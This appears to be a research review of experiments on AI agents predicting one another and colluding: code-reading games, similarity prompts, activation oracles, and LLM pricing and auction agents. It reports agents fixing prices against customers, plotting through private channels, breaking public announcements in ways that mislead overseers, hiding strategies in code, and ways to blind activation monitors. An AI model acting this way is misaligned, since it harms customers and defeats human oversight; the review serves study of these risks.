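A rival's code is useful to a model only if the model can work out what the code will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models can do this, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs ran from 23 to 278 lines, and 85 of them made some choices at random. Each model read a program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

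The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, even though the researchers had removed all comments and any class names that gave the strategy away. When they also replaced the other names in the code with random text, it still scored 84 percent. Reasoning step by step helped a lot. Mistral Small, a fairly small open model, scored 40 percent when it had to answer at once and 80 percent when it could reason first.

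When allowed to reason first, eleven of the twelve models were accurate enough that they would sustain the sellers' High price. This assumes that a seller's program misjudges loyal and disloyal rivals equally often. If its accuracy is a, it responds to a betrayal with probability a and raises a false alarm with probability 1 − a. The High price then survives if a is at least 0.4 + 1.6(1 − a), which means an accuracy of about 0.77 or higher.

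The test was easier than a real market, though. The people who wrote the programs weren't trying to hide anything, and the question was about an opponent that ignores code. The test also included nothing like the circular problem that Löb's theorem solves for DUPOC, which arises when two pricing programs read each other.

### Writing programs that a rival will read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models write the programs themselves. Two copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, played ten matches against each other. Before each match, each copy read the program its opponent had used in the last match and wrote a new one of its own. The programs then played ten rounds, and each received the other's current code as it ran.

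In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The second game, the Coin Game, was played on a small grid where red and blue coins appeared. A player got 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin was the other player's colour, the other player lost 2.

The models played under three sets of instructions. Selfish agents were told to maximise their score. Cooperative agents were told to do the same as cooperatively as they could, without deceiving anyone, and to defend themselves if necessary. Deceptive agents could mislead their opponent, including through how they wrote their code.

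All three types generally earned most against cooperative agents, which lost some, but not much, to the other two. Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. One deceptive agent planned to look one move ahead in the Coin Game and to hide this behind a decoy function and a misleading comment. The program it wrote had neither, and its search through possible moves was plainly visible in the code.

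The models clearly used what they read. A language model acting as judge found that only about 10 percent of new programs had no link to the opponent's previous one. But the programs themselves made much less use of the other side's current code after the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which answers a betrayal one round later. The models could have responded in the same round but mostly relied on ordinary retaliation, with an L of 1. The researchers ran no comparison with the code hidden, so the results don't show how much cooperation came from reading it.

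To see which instructions would prevail over time, the researchers simulated a population in which agents that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over whatever the starting mixture. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents, so the result depended on which type was common at the start.

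A smaller experiment tested whether programs can cooperate without being exact copies of each other, as CliqueBot requires. The researchers asked two copies of DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, without letting the two copies coordinate. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. Once both had cooperated, they kept cooperating 305 times out of 306. Customers may therefore get less protection from separately written programs than CliqueBot's fragility suggests, at least when the same model writes both. However, the instructions also recommended opening with cooperation and falling back on rules such as tit for tat, which could produce much of this result even if the programs never compared code.

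All of these agents handed their decisions to a short program. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that agents can't simply exchange neural networks instead, partly because different sets of learned numbers can produce the same behaviour. In their method, a language model writes each player's strategy as code and revises it in response to the opponent's code, using game scores and software test results as feedback. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. These results show that models can adapt to each other's code, but they provide little evidence about trust between rivals, because players in such games have little reason to betray each other.

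### Being told how alike the other player is

Two systems that run on language models could easily learn that they are alike, even if they never exchange code. Kundu and colleagues, whose similarity equilibrium describes how such systems might reason, also tested nine models in August 2026 on a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. They told each model that the other player's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times.

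| Model | Cooperation as reported similarity rose from 0 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always, reaching "always" at a similarity between 60 and 80 percent |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70 percent at a similarity of 80 percent, then fell to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two actions throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

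Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a rate such as 70 percent, but they are enough to distinguish "never" from "always". When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

The models' written reasoning matches the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Those that cooperated often treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and some calculated that cooperating is better when the score is above 50 percent. GPT 5.4 mini argued that defecting is better whatever the other player does. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes gave the same argument at 100 percent similarity and added that an identical player would reach the same conclusion, so both would defect.

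The models also responded to the size of the rewards. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10 and kept the gain from a lone betrayal at 1, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10 to 30 percent. Sellers with a lot to gain from a high price might therefore need very little similarity to reach it.

The models cooperated less in a game with three players, who each chose whether to pay into a shared fund. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 percent of the time, Claude stopped cooperating, and only Gemini still cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60 percent. The similarity equilibrium doesn't explain this drop, because its threshold in this game is also 50 percent. It may be harder for the models to reason about two other players at once.

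A similarity score should matter only if it measures something relevant. In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from a named test, such as one of moral choices, personality or everyday interests. The choice of test made little difference. In some cases the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls that had nothing to do with either player. Gemini and Claude cooperated anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the score as noise, but when it reached 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

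The prompt's wording also affected whether the models cooperated. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemma defected when the prompt described the players as "20 percent different" instead of "80 percent similar", and it cooperated only when the difference was zero.

The researchers also calculated real similarity scores by comparing five models' answers on four tests. Agreement was at least 62 percent on three of them. On the fourth, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models often disagreed. When the models received these low scores, they almost always defected and earned an average of 1.02. When each model instead read another's answers and reasoning on the same exam and judged the similarity itself, it gave high scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

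A seller could easily exploit a rival's trust in a mistaken score by showing it an impressive but meaningless number, waiting for it to charge High, and then undercutting it. Customers would gain from the undercutting. They would lose if both sellers believed the number, because both would keep charging High even though neither could really predict the other. Kundu and colleagues expect that future models could examine such scores more critically, so this second outcome may not last.

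### Contracts, records and promises

Players can also learn what others will do by means other than code and similarity. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these in *CoopEval*, using six models and four games in which each player gains by defecting. They tried every combination of models and rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates fully.

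| What the players could use | Average over all pairings | After better-scoring models became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Records of a new partner's past choices | 0.32 | Not measured |
| The same, plus records of that partner's past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
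| A contract with payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The mediator's plan is public. For example, it might cooperate on everyone's behalf if all players hand it their decision, but defect on behalf of those who did if any player doesn't. With contracts and mediators, the agents first proposed their own versions and voted on them. One good proposal was often enough, and in most games some proposal won every player's approval at least 70 percent of the time.

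Both are commitment devices, and they worked better than information about past behaviour. More detailed records did slightly worse than simple ones. The models also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with one who had no record. So a history that makes an agent easier to predict doesn't necessarily make other agents trust it.

The last column comes from a simulation like Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's, in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The switching drove out the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism to support cooperation. When there was repetition, contracts or mediators, it drove out the models that handled those mechanisms badly, and cooperation became nearly universal. Commercial pressure to choose the best-performing agent could therefore spread collusion as well as useful cooperation, even if nobody selects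 for either.

Kundu and colleagues place similarity scores among the three best mechanisms. Scores from the tests of moral choices and personality captured about 72 percent of the gain from cooperation, just above mediation. But Kundu and colleagues measured this only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Tewolde and colleagues averaged their figures over four games, and their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues left code reading for future work, so nobody can yet rank it against contracts under the same conditions.

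The easiest way to show an intention is to announce it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round the agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. How often they broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who made the least effort, but broke it 62 percent of the time in a game where somebody had to volunteer. Llama 4 Maverick went against 98.6 percent of its announcements in a game about whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded.

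In the games with the most broken promises, models had usually described the betrayal in their private plans beforehand. Those plans are also generated text, so they may not reveal what drives a model's choice.

A promise can be informative even if it is usually broken. In one game, diners split a bill equally, which tempts each of them to order an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7 percent of the time and Llama 98.4 percent. GPT ended up with expensive meals and the low payoff that comes with them. Llama usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Anyone who knew these habits could predict both models very well by assuming the opposite of what they announced, but an observer who believed the announcements would nearly always be wrong. Agents could therefore predict each other while their messages misled the people overseeing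 them, even if every message were public.

Groups that mixed different models had more trouble. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk, which gave one side higher payoffs throughout. This may make collusion harder when rival firms use different models, though ten rounds is a short time to learn a partner's habits.

### Reading another model's activations

A promise can be false and a similarity score can be meaningless, so the most useful thing to read would be what a model is computing as it decides. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The method works in three steps:

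1. Run the target model on some text and record its activations at one of its layers.
2. Give a second model, the oracle, a question with placeholders in it, and add the recorded activations to the oracle's own at those positions.
3. Read the oracle's answer, which it gives in ordinary language.

They trained each oracle on about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to identify the instructions the target had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after a passage. They then tested the oracles on models that researchers had trained to hold information without revealing it.

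| What the oracle had to find | Accuracy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction that the target was following | 59% | 52% for the best earlier tool that looks inside a model |
| A secret word that the target hinted at but never said | 21% | 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside a model |
| Facts about invented people that the target had learned in training | About 14% for open models, 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 | About 5% for an untrained open model |

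The oracles were better than earlier methods on most tasks but still unreliable. The low figure for facts may be partly due to the target models, which often failed when questions about those facts were rephrased.

If a tool that finds a hidden instruction 59 percent of the time detected planned price cuts at the same rate, it would exceed the two sellers' response threshold of 0.4. The High price would still survive only if false alarms happened less than about 12 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express doubt, and found that the oracles often guess when uncertain. A seller that treated every guess as correct could easily start a price war by mistake.

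*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. The study also examines how often an oracle gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, as another possible signal of correctness.

More training can even make an oracle worse at reading activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles further on the activations of target models with secret words. The oracles could then develop blind spots for the concepts they were supposed to reveal. Someone who wanted to hide a plan might exploit this by influencing an oracle's training data. The target models in the 2025 tests had learned only to keep a secret from a person asking questions, not to deceive an oracle, so a system trained to hide its activations might be harder to read.

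More specialised tools do better. Rose and colleagues trained classifiers to spot colluding agents, and these were almost perfect in their blackjack test. But the classifiers detected only collusion and needed training examples of it. To read a rival's pricing system this way, a firm would need examples of that system preparing to undercut.

Karvonen and colleagues tested each oracle only on the model it came from and on retrained versions of that model. They cite earlier work in which models could interpret a different model's activations, but explained their own better. Reading activations may therefore work best between systems that share a base model, which are also the systems most likely to predict each other without it. Computing time is a small obstacle, as training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end chip. Access is a larger obstacle, because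 even a firm that runs its own copy of a rival's open-weight model would need the rival's private instructions and data to reproduce the activations behind a particular decision. The published tests don't include one in which two AI systems read each other's activations and then decide whether to cooperate.

### Who pays for the cooperation

Almost every game in these experiments counts only the players' payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues' scale would give the two sellers 0 for charging Low and 1 for charging High, regardless of the customers' loss.

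Tewolde and colleagues and Kundu and colleagues both used the Traveler's Dilemma, which the second group describes as a contest between two sellers. Each seller picks a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. The experiments count it as full cooperation when both sellers choose 5. If each seller's payoff is what its buyers pay, buyers pay a total of 10 when both sellers choose 5 and 4 when both choose 2. Under the similarity equilibrium, 5 is the only stable price once similarity is above two thirds.

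Tewolde and colleagues share Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's concern about collusion, but neither group's experiments can show how readily the models would collude. The instructions told the models to maximise their own points and did not mention anyone who could lose as a result. A model might hold back if it were told that customers were paying, or it might not. Outsiders in these games also had no way to refuse to buy, complain or offer one of the players a better deal. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used only two players at a time and left for later work the question of whether two agents would join forces against a third.

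*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) is a clear example of a study that leaves out the outsider. Its agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, such as network capacity, and each agent's share equals its share of the total bids. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 when they compete. Each gets half the resource, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying.

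The researchers told the agents that if they all lowered their bids by the same factor, each would get the same share for less money. They also advised the agents to signal cooperation with low bids and to punish anyone who took advantage. In one run, the bids soon fell to 0.1 and 0.2. This cut the network operator's income from 1 to 0.3, but the researchers counted only the agents' payoffs and used the term "social optimum" for the outcome the agents were approaching. The agents often cited fairness in their reasoning, meaning fairness to each other.

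Groups of more than two agents again moved towards the outcome that was best for the group when they could see each other's individual bids. Yao and colleagues found that groups that could see only the total, like the cartels that shared only combined sales figures, did not get close to that outcome, and the operator kept more of its income.

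## Experiments in which customers or other outsiders lose

The experiments on code and similarity mostly leave out customers, but pricing experiments let researchers calculate how much customers lose when prices are high. A seller in these experiments might raise its price because it has seen its rivals' past prices, exchanged messages with them, or knows how they work. Researchers have tested the effects of seeing past prices and exchanging messages, but have done little to test the effect of knowing a rival's design.

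### High prices without code reading

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn in the long run, given the prices both sellers charged last time. Each program usually picks the price with the best estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and it updates its estimates after each round. Two of these programs, which could not read each other's code or communicate, learned to charge more than competing sellers would. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price over several rounds.

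Other researchers objected that prices like these can result from too little experimentation, without any strategy behind them. The programs also needed very long training, so firms seemed unlikely to use them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, answered the objection about training by putting two GPT-4 agents in the same market. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Each was told to seek long-run profit, but not that its rival was a computer. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

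In this market each unit costs 1 to supply, customers differ in which seller they prefer, and they can also buy nothing. Two competing sellers would each charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives a formula for customers' surplus. When n sellers all charge the same price p, it comes to

0.25 × ln(1 + n·e^(4(2 − p))) per customer.

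With two sellers, customers' surplus is 0.72 at the competitive price and 0.33 at the monopoly price, so customers lose 54 percent of it under full collusion. Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of GPT-4 sellers with each of two versions of the instructions. When the instructions repeated that the agent should protect its profits, the sellers earned almost as much as a monopolist. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

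To find out why the agents kept prices up, the researchers reset the markets to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with one sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's price by about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The researchers reported in 2026 that the main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

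### Hiding one seller's prices from the other

These experiments compare the sellers' prices with a calculated benchmark, so they don't show how much the high prices depend on sellers seeing each other's past prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* by letting one of two sellers see its rival's past prices, while the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. The researchers ran each condition ten times with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and five times with GPT-5-mini. Putting the average prices from these runs into the surplus formula gives the customers' loss.

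| Sellers | Who sees the rival's past prices | Average price | Customers' loss compared with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Both | 1.80 | 41% |
| DeepSeek | One | 1.58 | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | Both | 2.31 | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | One | 2.09 | 69% |

In one typical DeepSeek run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices settled on 1.60 and did not follow when the rival tried a higher price. The rival then undercut it at 1.55. Hiding prices helped customers much less when the sellers ran on GPT-5-mini. Those sellers also charged well above the monopoly price. At a price of 2.31, each earned only about 8 percent more than it would have by competing, while customers lost most of their surplus.

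Keppo and colleagues did not test a market in which neither seller could see the other's prices. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of having less information from the effect of one seller knowing more than the other.

They also varied the number of DeepSeek sellers. The average price was 2.00 with three sellers and 1.63 with four. Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds, and the lowest of their final prices averaged 1.51. The paper reports that last figure as only 3 percent above the competitive price, but uses the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Compared with these, prices were about 46 percent too high with three sellers, 23 percent with four and 15 percent with five, and customers lost about 62, 29 and at least 18 percent of their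 surplus, respectively. Collusion weakened beyond three sellers, as the response threshold would suggest, but customers were still paying for it with five.

Telling the sellers to avoid collusion had a larger effect than any of these changes. With two GPT-5-mini sellers, it lowered the average price from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. This may not work everywhere. *Institutional AI* tested GPT-5 Mini and two other models in markets where sellers choose quantities. According to Lee's summary, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion there, but outside enforcement did.

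### Sellers that run on the same model

Two sellers can use the same model without knowing it. Lee tested whether this makes collusion easier, using markets with four sellers and cheap models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. The sellers could see all prices from the last 20 rounds, but they could not send messages and were not told which models the others used. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with the models' reasoning switched off or set to its minimum.

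| Sellers | Extra profit, as a share of what a full cartel would gain | Customers' loss compared with competition |
|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 72% | 77% |
| Four Claude | 79% | 51% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 16% |
| Four GPT | −15% | 72% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 65% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 20% |
| One of each | 2% | 4% |

Customers did best when every seller used a different model. On average, they lost about 33 percent of their surplus in markets with two models, compared with 54 percent in markets with one. But with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, customers lost more than with four Claude sellers, and the sellers came closest to a full cartel's profit. On average, the sellers' extra profit was not clearly different between mixed and single-model markets. The sellers' profits therefore depended more on which models were in the market than on whether the sellers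 all used the same one.

Customers could also lose when the sellers gained nothing. The GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so sellers and customers both did badly. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stuck at 3.00. Each seller in those markets earned less than half what it would have earned by competing, and customers lost about 98 percent of their surplus. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement.

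Fear of retaliation explains little of why prices stayed high. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18 percent. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged less on average (1.79, compared with 1.85 for Gemini) and earned more. By round 30, the Gemini and Claude sellers had mostly stopped changing their prices, so customers kept paying whatever price the market had reached.

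The sellers didn't know each other's models, but one that did could have predicted a Gemini or Claude rival's first price perfectly. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model.

Larger differences between the sellers may protect customers better. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the two never settled on a stable price, and the lowest price at the end averaged between 1.51 and 1.58. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one slowed collusion but left the average price at 1.78, almost as high as with two copies of the larger model. Some models also compete hard when both sellers use the same one. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), two sellers running on Llama 3.3 70B charged less than pairs of human sellers did.

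Customers can also lose when the systems involved have different jobs. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates customers who shop through AI agents, a platform that ranks products for those agents, and sellers that can manipulate the agents. When the platform and the sellers both learned from experience, customers' surplus fell by 37 percent compared with a market where the platform ranked by quality and the sellers did not manipulate. The surplus fell by 27 percent when only the platform learned, and rose by almost 10 percent when only the sellers learned, because sellers of better products manipulated more. The platform and the sellers never agreed on anything, but the harm when both learned was far greater than the separate effects would suggest.

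### When sellers can talk

Sellers who can message each other can propose a price instead of waiting for one to develop through bidding. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) compares 30-round auctions with and without such messages. In a double auction, buyers name the prices they would pay and sellers name the prices they would accept. When sellers could message each other, their asking prices stayed above the competitive level and moved closer together. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above that level after the first ten rounds.

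The sellers that could talk still earned less in total over the 30 rounds, perhaps because their high asking prices lost them sales. If so, buyers also missed out on some purchases, which a comparison of prices would not show. Towards the end, the sellers became better at turning high asking prices into profit, so a longer auction might have been worse for buyers.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an online post, describes auctions with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat channel. The instructions told each agent to maximise its profit and said that another system handled risk checks. They did not suggest any use for the chat. With each of the 13 models, sellers used the chat to propose minimum prices, and some also took turns winning the best trades.

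OpenAI's o3 model then read the logs and rated each seller's conduct for illegality on a scale of 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4. These scores are o3's judgments of the conversations, and o3 was itself one of the models tested. They don't measure how much buyers lost. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller gave a rough idea of the loss when it wrote that the sellers had pushed the market price from 66 to 83, which would cost a buyer 17 more per unit.

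In some of these auctions, sellers could message buyers but not other sellers. A Claude Opus 4 seller agreed with one buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64. The auction set the price halfway between, at 52, and they repeated the arrangement six times. This probably hurt the other sellers and buyers, who had less chance of being matched with either of them. Blocking messages between competitors may therefore change who the outsiders are without removing the harm.

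### Private channels inside a team

The outsiders can also be teammates who are supposed to share a goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that divide up software tasks, route hospital patients or schedule meetings. Each team has a common score, so the researchers can calculate how much a plot among some of its members lowers that score.

The researchers gave two agents in a team a private channel, without suggesting that they misuse it, and compared the results with results on the same problems when all messages were public. They calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. They measured the pair's advantage as the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. A language model also read the conversations and scored them for collusion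 from 0 to 5.

Of 19 models, 11 showed a larger advantage for the pair with the private channel. That is weak evidence, since about half would do so by chance if the channel had no effect. The advantage rose by an average of 0.31, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, while the collusion score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The private channel therefore reliably increased suspicious talk but did not reliably benefit the pair. GPT-4.1-mini showed a clear gain in a larger test on 50 problems, but the researchers had picked it for that test because it stood out in the first one. Some of these effects could also come from having an extra channel rather than from its privacy.

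How much the team lost depended on the agents' instructions and on which agents were involved. In the hospital task, one agent controls the shared supplies, and a team shortfall of 0 is the best possible result. When pairs that included the supplies agent were told to benefit themselves, the shortfall was between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as for honest teams. When they were told to damage the team's work, it was between 0.16 and 0.30. Pairs without the supplies agent had less power to help themselves, but their attempts to do so sometimes hurt the team more, with shortfalls of up to 0.19.

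In the software task, the researchers had a monitor read the private channel and report any plotting to the rest of the team. This reduced the advantage of GPT-5.4-mini pairs instructed to collude from 3.80 to 0.42.

### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that both varies how much of each other's design AI systems can read and measures what outsiders lose. Keppo and colleagues come closest, but they varied only access to past prices.

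The two-seller market would suit such an experiment because its customers lose only when both sellers charge High. The customers' average surplus is 25 minus 9 times the share of rounds in which both do.

The first part would test code reading alone. Two language models would each write a program that chooses a High or Low price for a single round. At run time, each program would receive the other's code with probability d and a blank otherwise. The draws would be independent, and the researchers would tell the models d before they write their programs. With only one round, neither program could use past prices or retaliate later. The researchers would strip comments from the code because they could carry messages.

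The theoretical prediction depends on what a program does when it sees a blank. If both programs charge High in that case, High is stable only if d is at least 0.4, the response threshold. More cautious programs charge High only after reading code that matches their own. If both sellers use such a program, a seller that keeps it earns 5 + 3d² on average and one that switches earns at most 5, so the agreement is stable whenever d is above zero. But both sellers charge High only when both programs see the other's code, which happens with probability d². The table shows the customers' surplus for each kind of program, assuming the sellers use it whenever it is stable and otherwise charge Low.

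| Chance of seeing the rival's code (d) | Programs that charge High on a blank | Programs that charge Low on a blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 24.6 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 21.8 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |

A sudden fall in the surplus would suggest that the programs are trusting, and a gradual fall would suggest that they are cautious. The models might also never collude, because both sellers charging Low is stable at every value of d.

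The experiment would need a control in which each seller receives code from another pair of sellers, labelled as its rival's. If this raised prices as much as the real code did, the sellers would be reacting to the belief that they can read each other. Some models reacted this way to a similarity score that came from coin tosses.

The second part would compare code reading with past prices and messages, using matches of 20 rounds. The researchers would switch each of the three on or off, giving eight combinations. In this market a seller can work out its rival's margin from its own sales, so sellers not meant to know past prices would get their sales figures only at the end of the match.

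For the messages, the researchers could adapt a protocol from *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026). Before each round, every seller either announces what kind of strategy it intends to use or stays silent. All sellers see the announcements, which are not binding. This fixed format would limit what the sellers could reveal about their design while discussing prices.

Because rounds within a match tend to resemble each other, each match should count as one observation. If most matches settle on one price, about 100 matches per combination would usually be enough to detect a rise from 40 to 60 percent in how often both sellers charge High. Such a rise would cost customers 1.8 a round. The second part would then take 32,000 pricing decisions, less than a fifth of the number in Lee's experiment. Testing several models, in matched and mixed pairs, would multiply the number of decisions.

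In half of the matches, the instructions could explain that customers lose money when prices are high, to test whether the models then charge less. In other matches, an agent acting for the customers could read both sellers' programs and offer the sellers 7 to stay at Low. This would show how much of their surplus customers keep when they can bargain too.

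## Evidence from markets where sellers could see each other's prices

Sellers have gained access to each other's prices many times, usually because a government published them or a data company sold them, and economists have measured what customers paid afterwards. The sellers were people, or pricing software that people had bought, and they could see each other's prices but not the plans behind them. These markets are still the closest thing to real-world evidence of how AI systems that can read each other might affect customers.

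### Danish concrete

In October 1993 Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete. Danish law called for the "largest possible transparency", and the Council expected builders to use the figures to find cheaper suppliers. Concrete makers posted list prices but gave builders confidential discounts averaging more than a quarter of the list price. The Council collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and published them roughly every quarter, with a delay of about three months.

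The Council released its first figures on 8 April 1994. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices for these grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent. Around Aarhus, Denmark, prices rose by 20 to 25 percent between April and July. At first, the four plants serving the city charged up to 30 percent above or below their average. By 1995 they were within 2 to 4 percent of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

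Neither a building boom nor rising costs explains the jump. Construction was recovering, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987 the industry made over 50 percent more concrete and still used only about 41 percent of its capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement became cheaper. Prices also rose less where the Council's figures were less useful to rivals. In Copenhagen the figures covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland the plants were too far apart to compete much.

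Still, the researchers had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the Council published nothing. The Council held some earlier data but refused to share it. So nobody can say exactly how much of the rise the publication caused. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996, after noting that invoice prices had moved closer to list prices only by rising.

The figures probably mattered despite their age because firms had no other reliable way to learn about secret discounts, and because so few plants could serve each builder that even slow retaliation would hurt a firm that gave them. Albaek and colleagues doubt that figures from a trade association would have had the same effect, because a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them.

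Builders could read the same figures as the concrete makers, and prices rose anyway. The study can't show how many builders used them.

### When customers compare prices

A published price informs both rivals and customers, and these effects work against each other. Suppose that a share m of the customers in the two-seller market compare prices, while the rest always go to their usual seller, half to each. A seller that undercuts now wins over only the customers who compare, so it earns 5 + 5m instead of 10. If the rival answers with probability d, the High price survives when

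(1 − d)(5 + 5m) + 5d ≤ 8, so d ≥ 1 − 0.6/m.

The response threshold is still 0.4 when everyone compares prices, but it falls to 0.25 when 80 percent do. It is zero when 60 percent or fewer do, because undercutting is then unprofitable even if the rival never responds.

Suppose 80 percent of customers compare prices and each seller would respond to one in ten cases of undercutting by a rival. The High price collapses. If the sellers then buy a data service that lets them respond to three in ten, the High price survives. But if customers get the same data and all of them start comparing prices, the response rate needed to sustain the High price rises to four in ten, and the High price collapses again.

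In 2012 the Chilean government made petrol stations post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The site covered the Santiago region in March and the whole country by July, so *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) could compare cities already on the site with cities not yet on it. Margins rose by about 9 percent on average, but they rose by about 12 percent in the poorest areas and fell by 4 percent in the richest.

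Luco counted how often people near each station searched for prices on a smartphone app, to separate drivers' use of the site from stations' use. Margins fell where searching was most common. But at low levels of searching, margins were higher where people searched somewhat more. The data don't distinguish drivers from station managers, who may have made some of those searches to check on rivals. People may also search more because they expect high prices, so the link between searching and margins is a correlation, unlike the estimate for the whole country.

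The stations gained more from the site than most drivers could. Luco roughly estimates that the average station earned an extra $27,000 in 2013. A driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week would have saved between $8 and $38 a year by always finding the cheapest station nearby instead of choosing one at random.

### Disclosure that mainly informed customers

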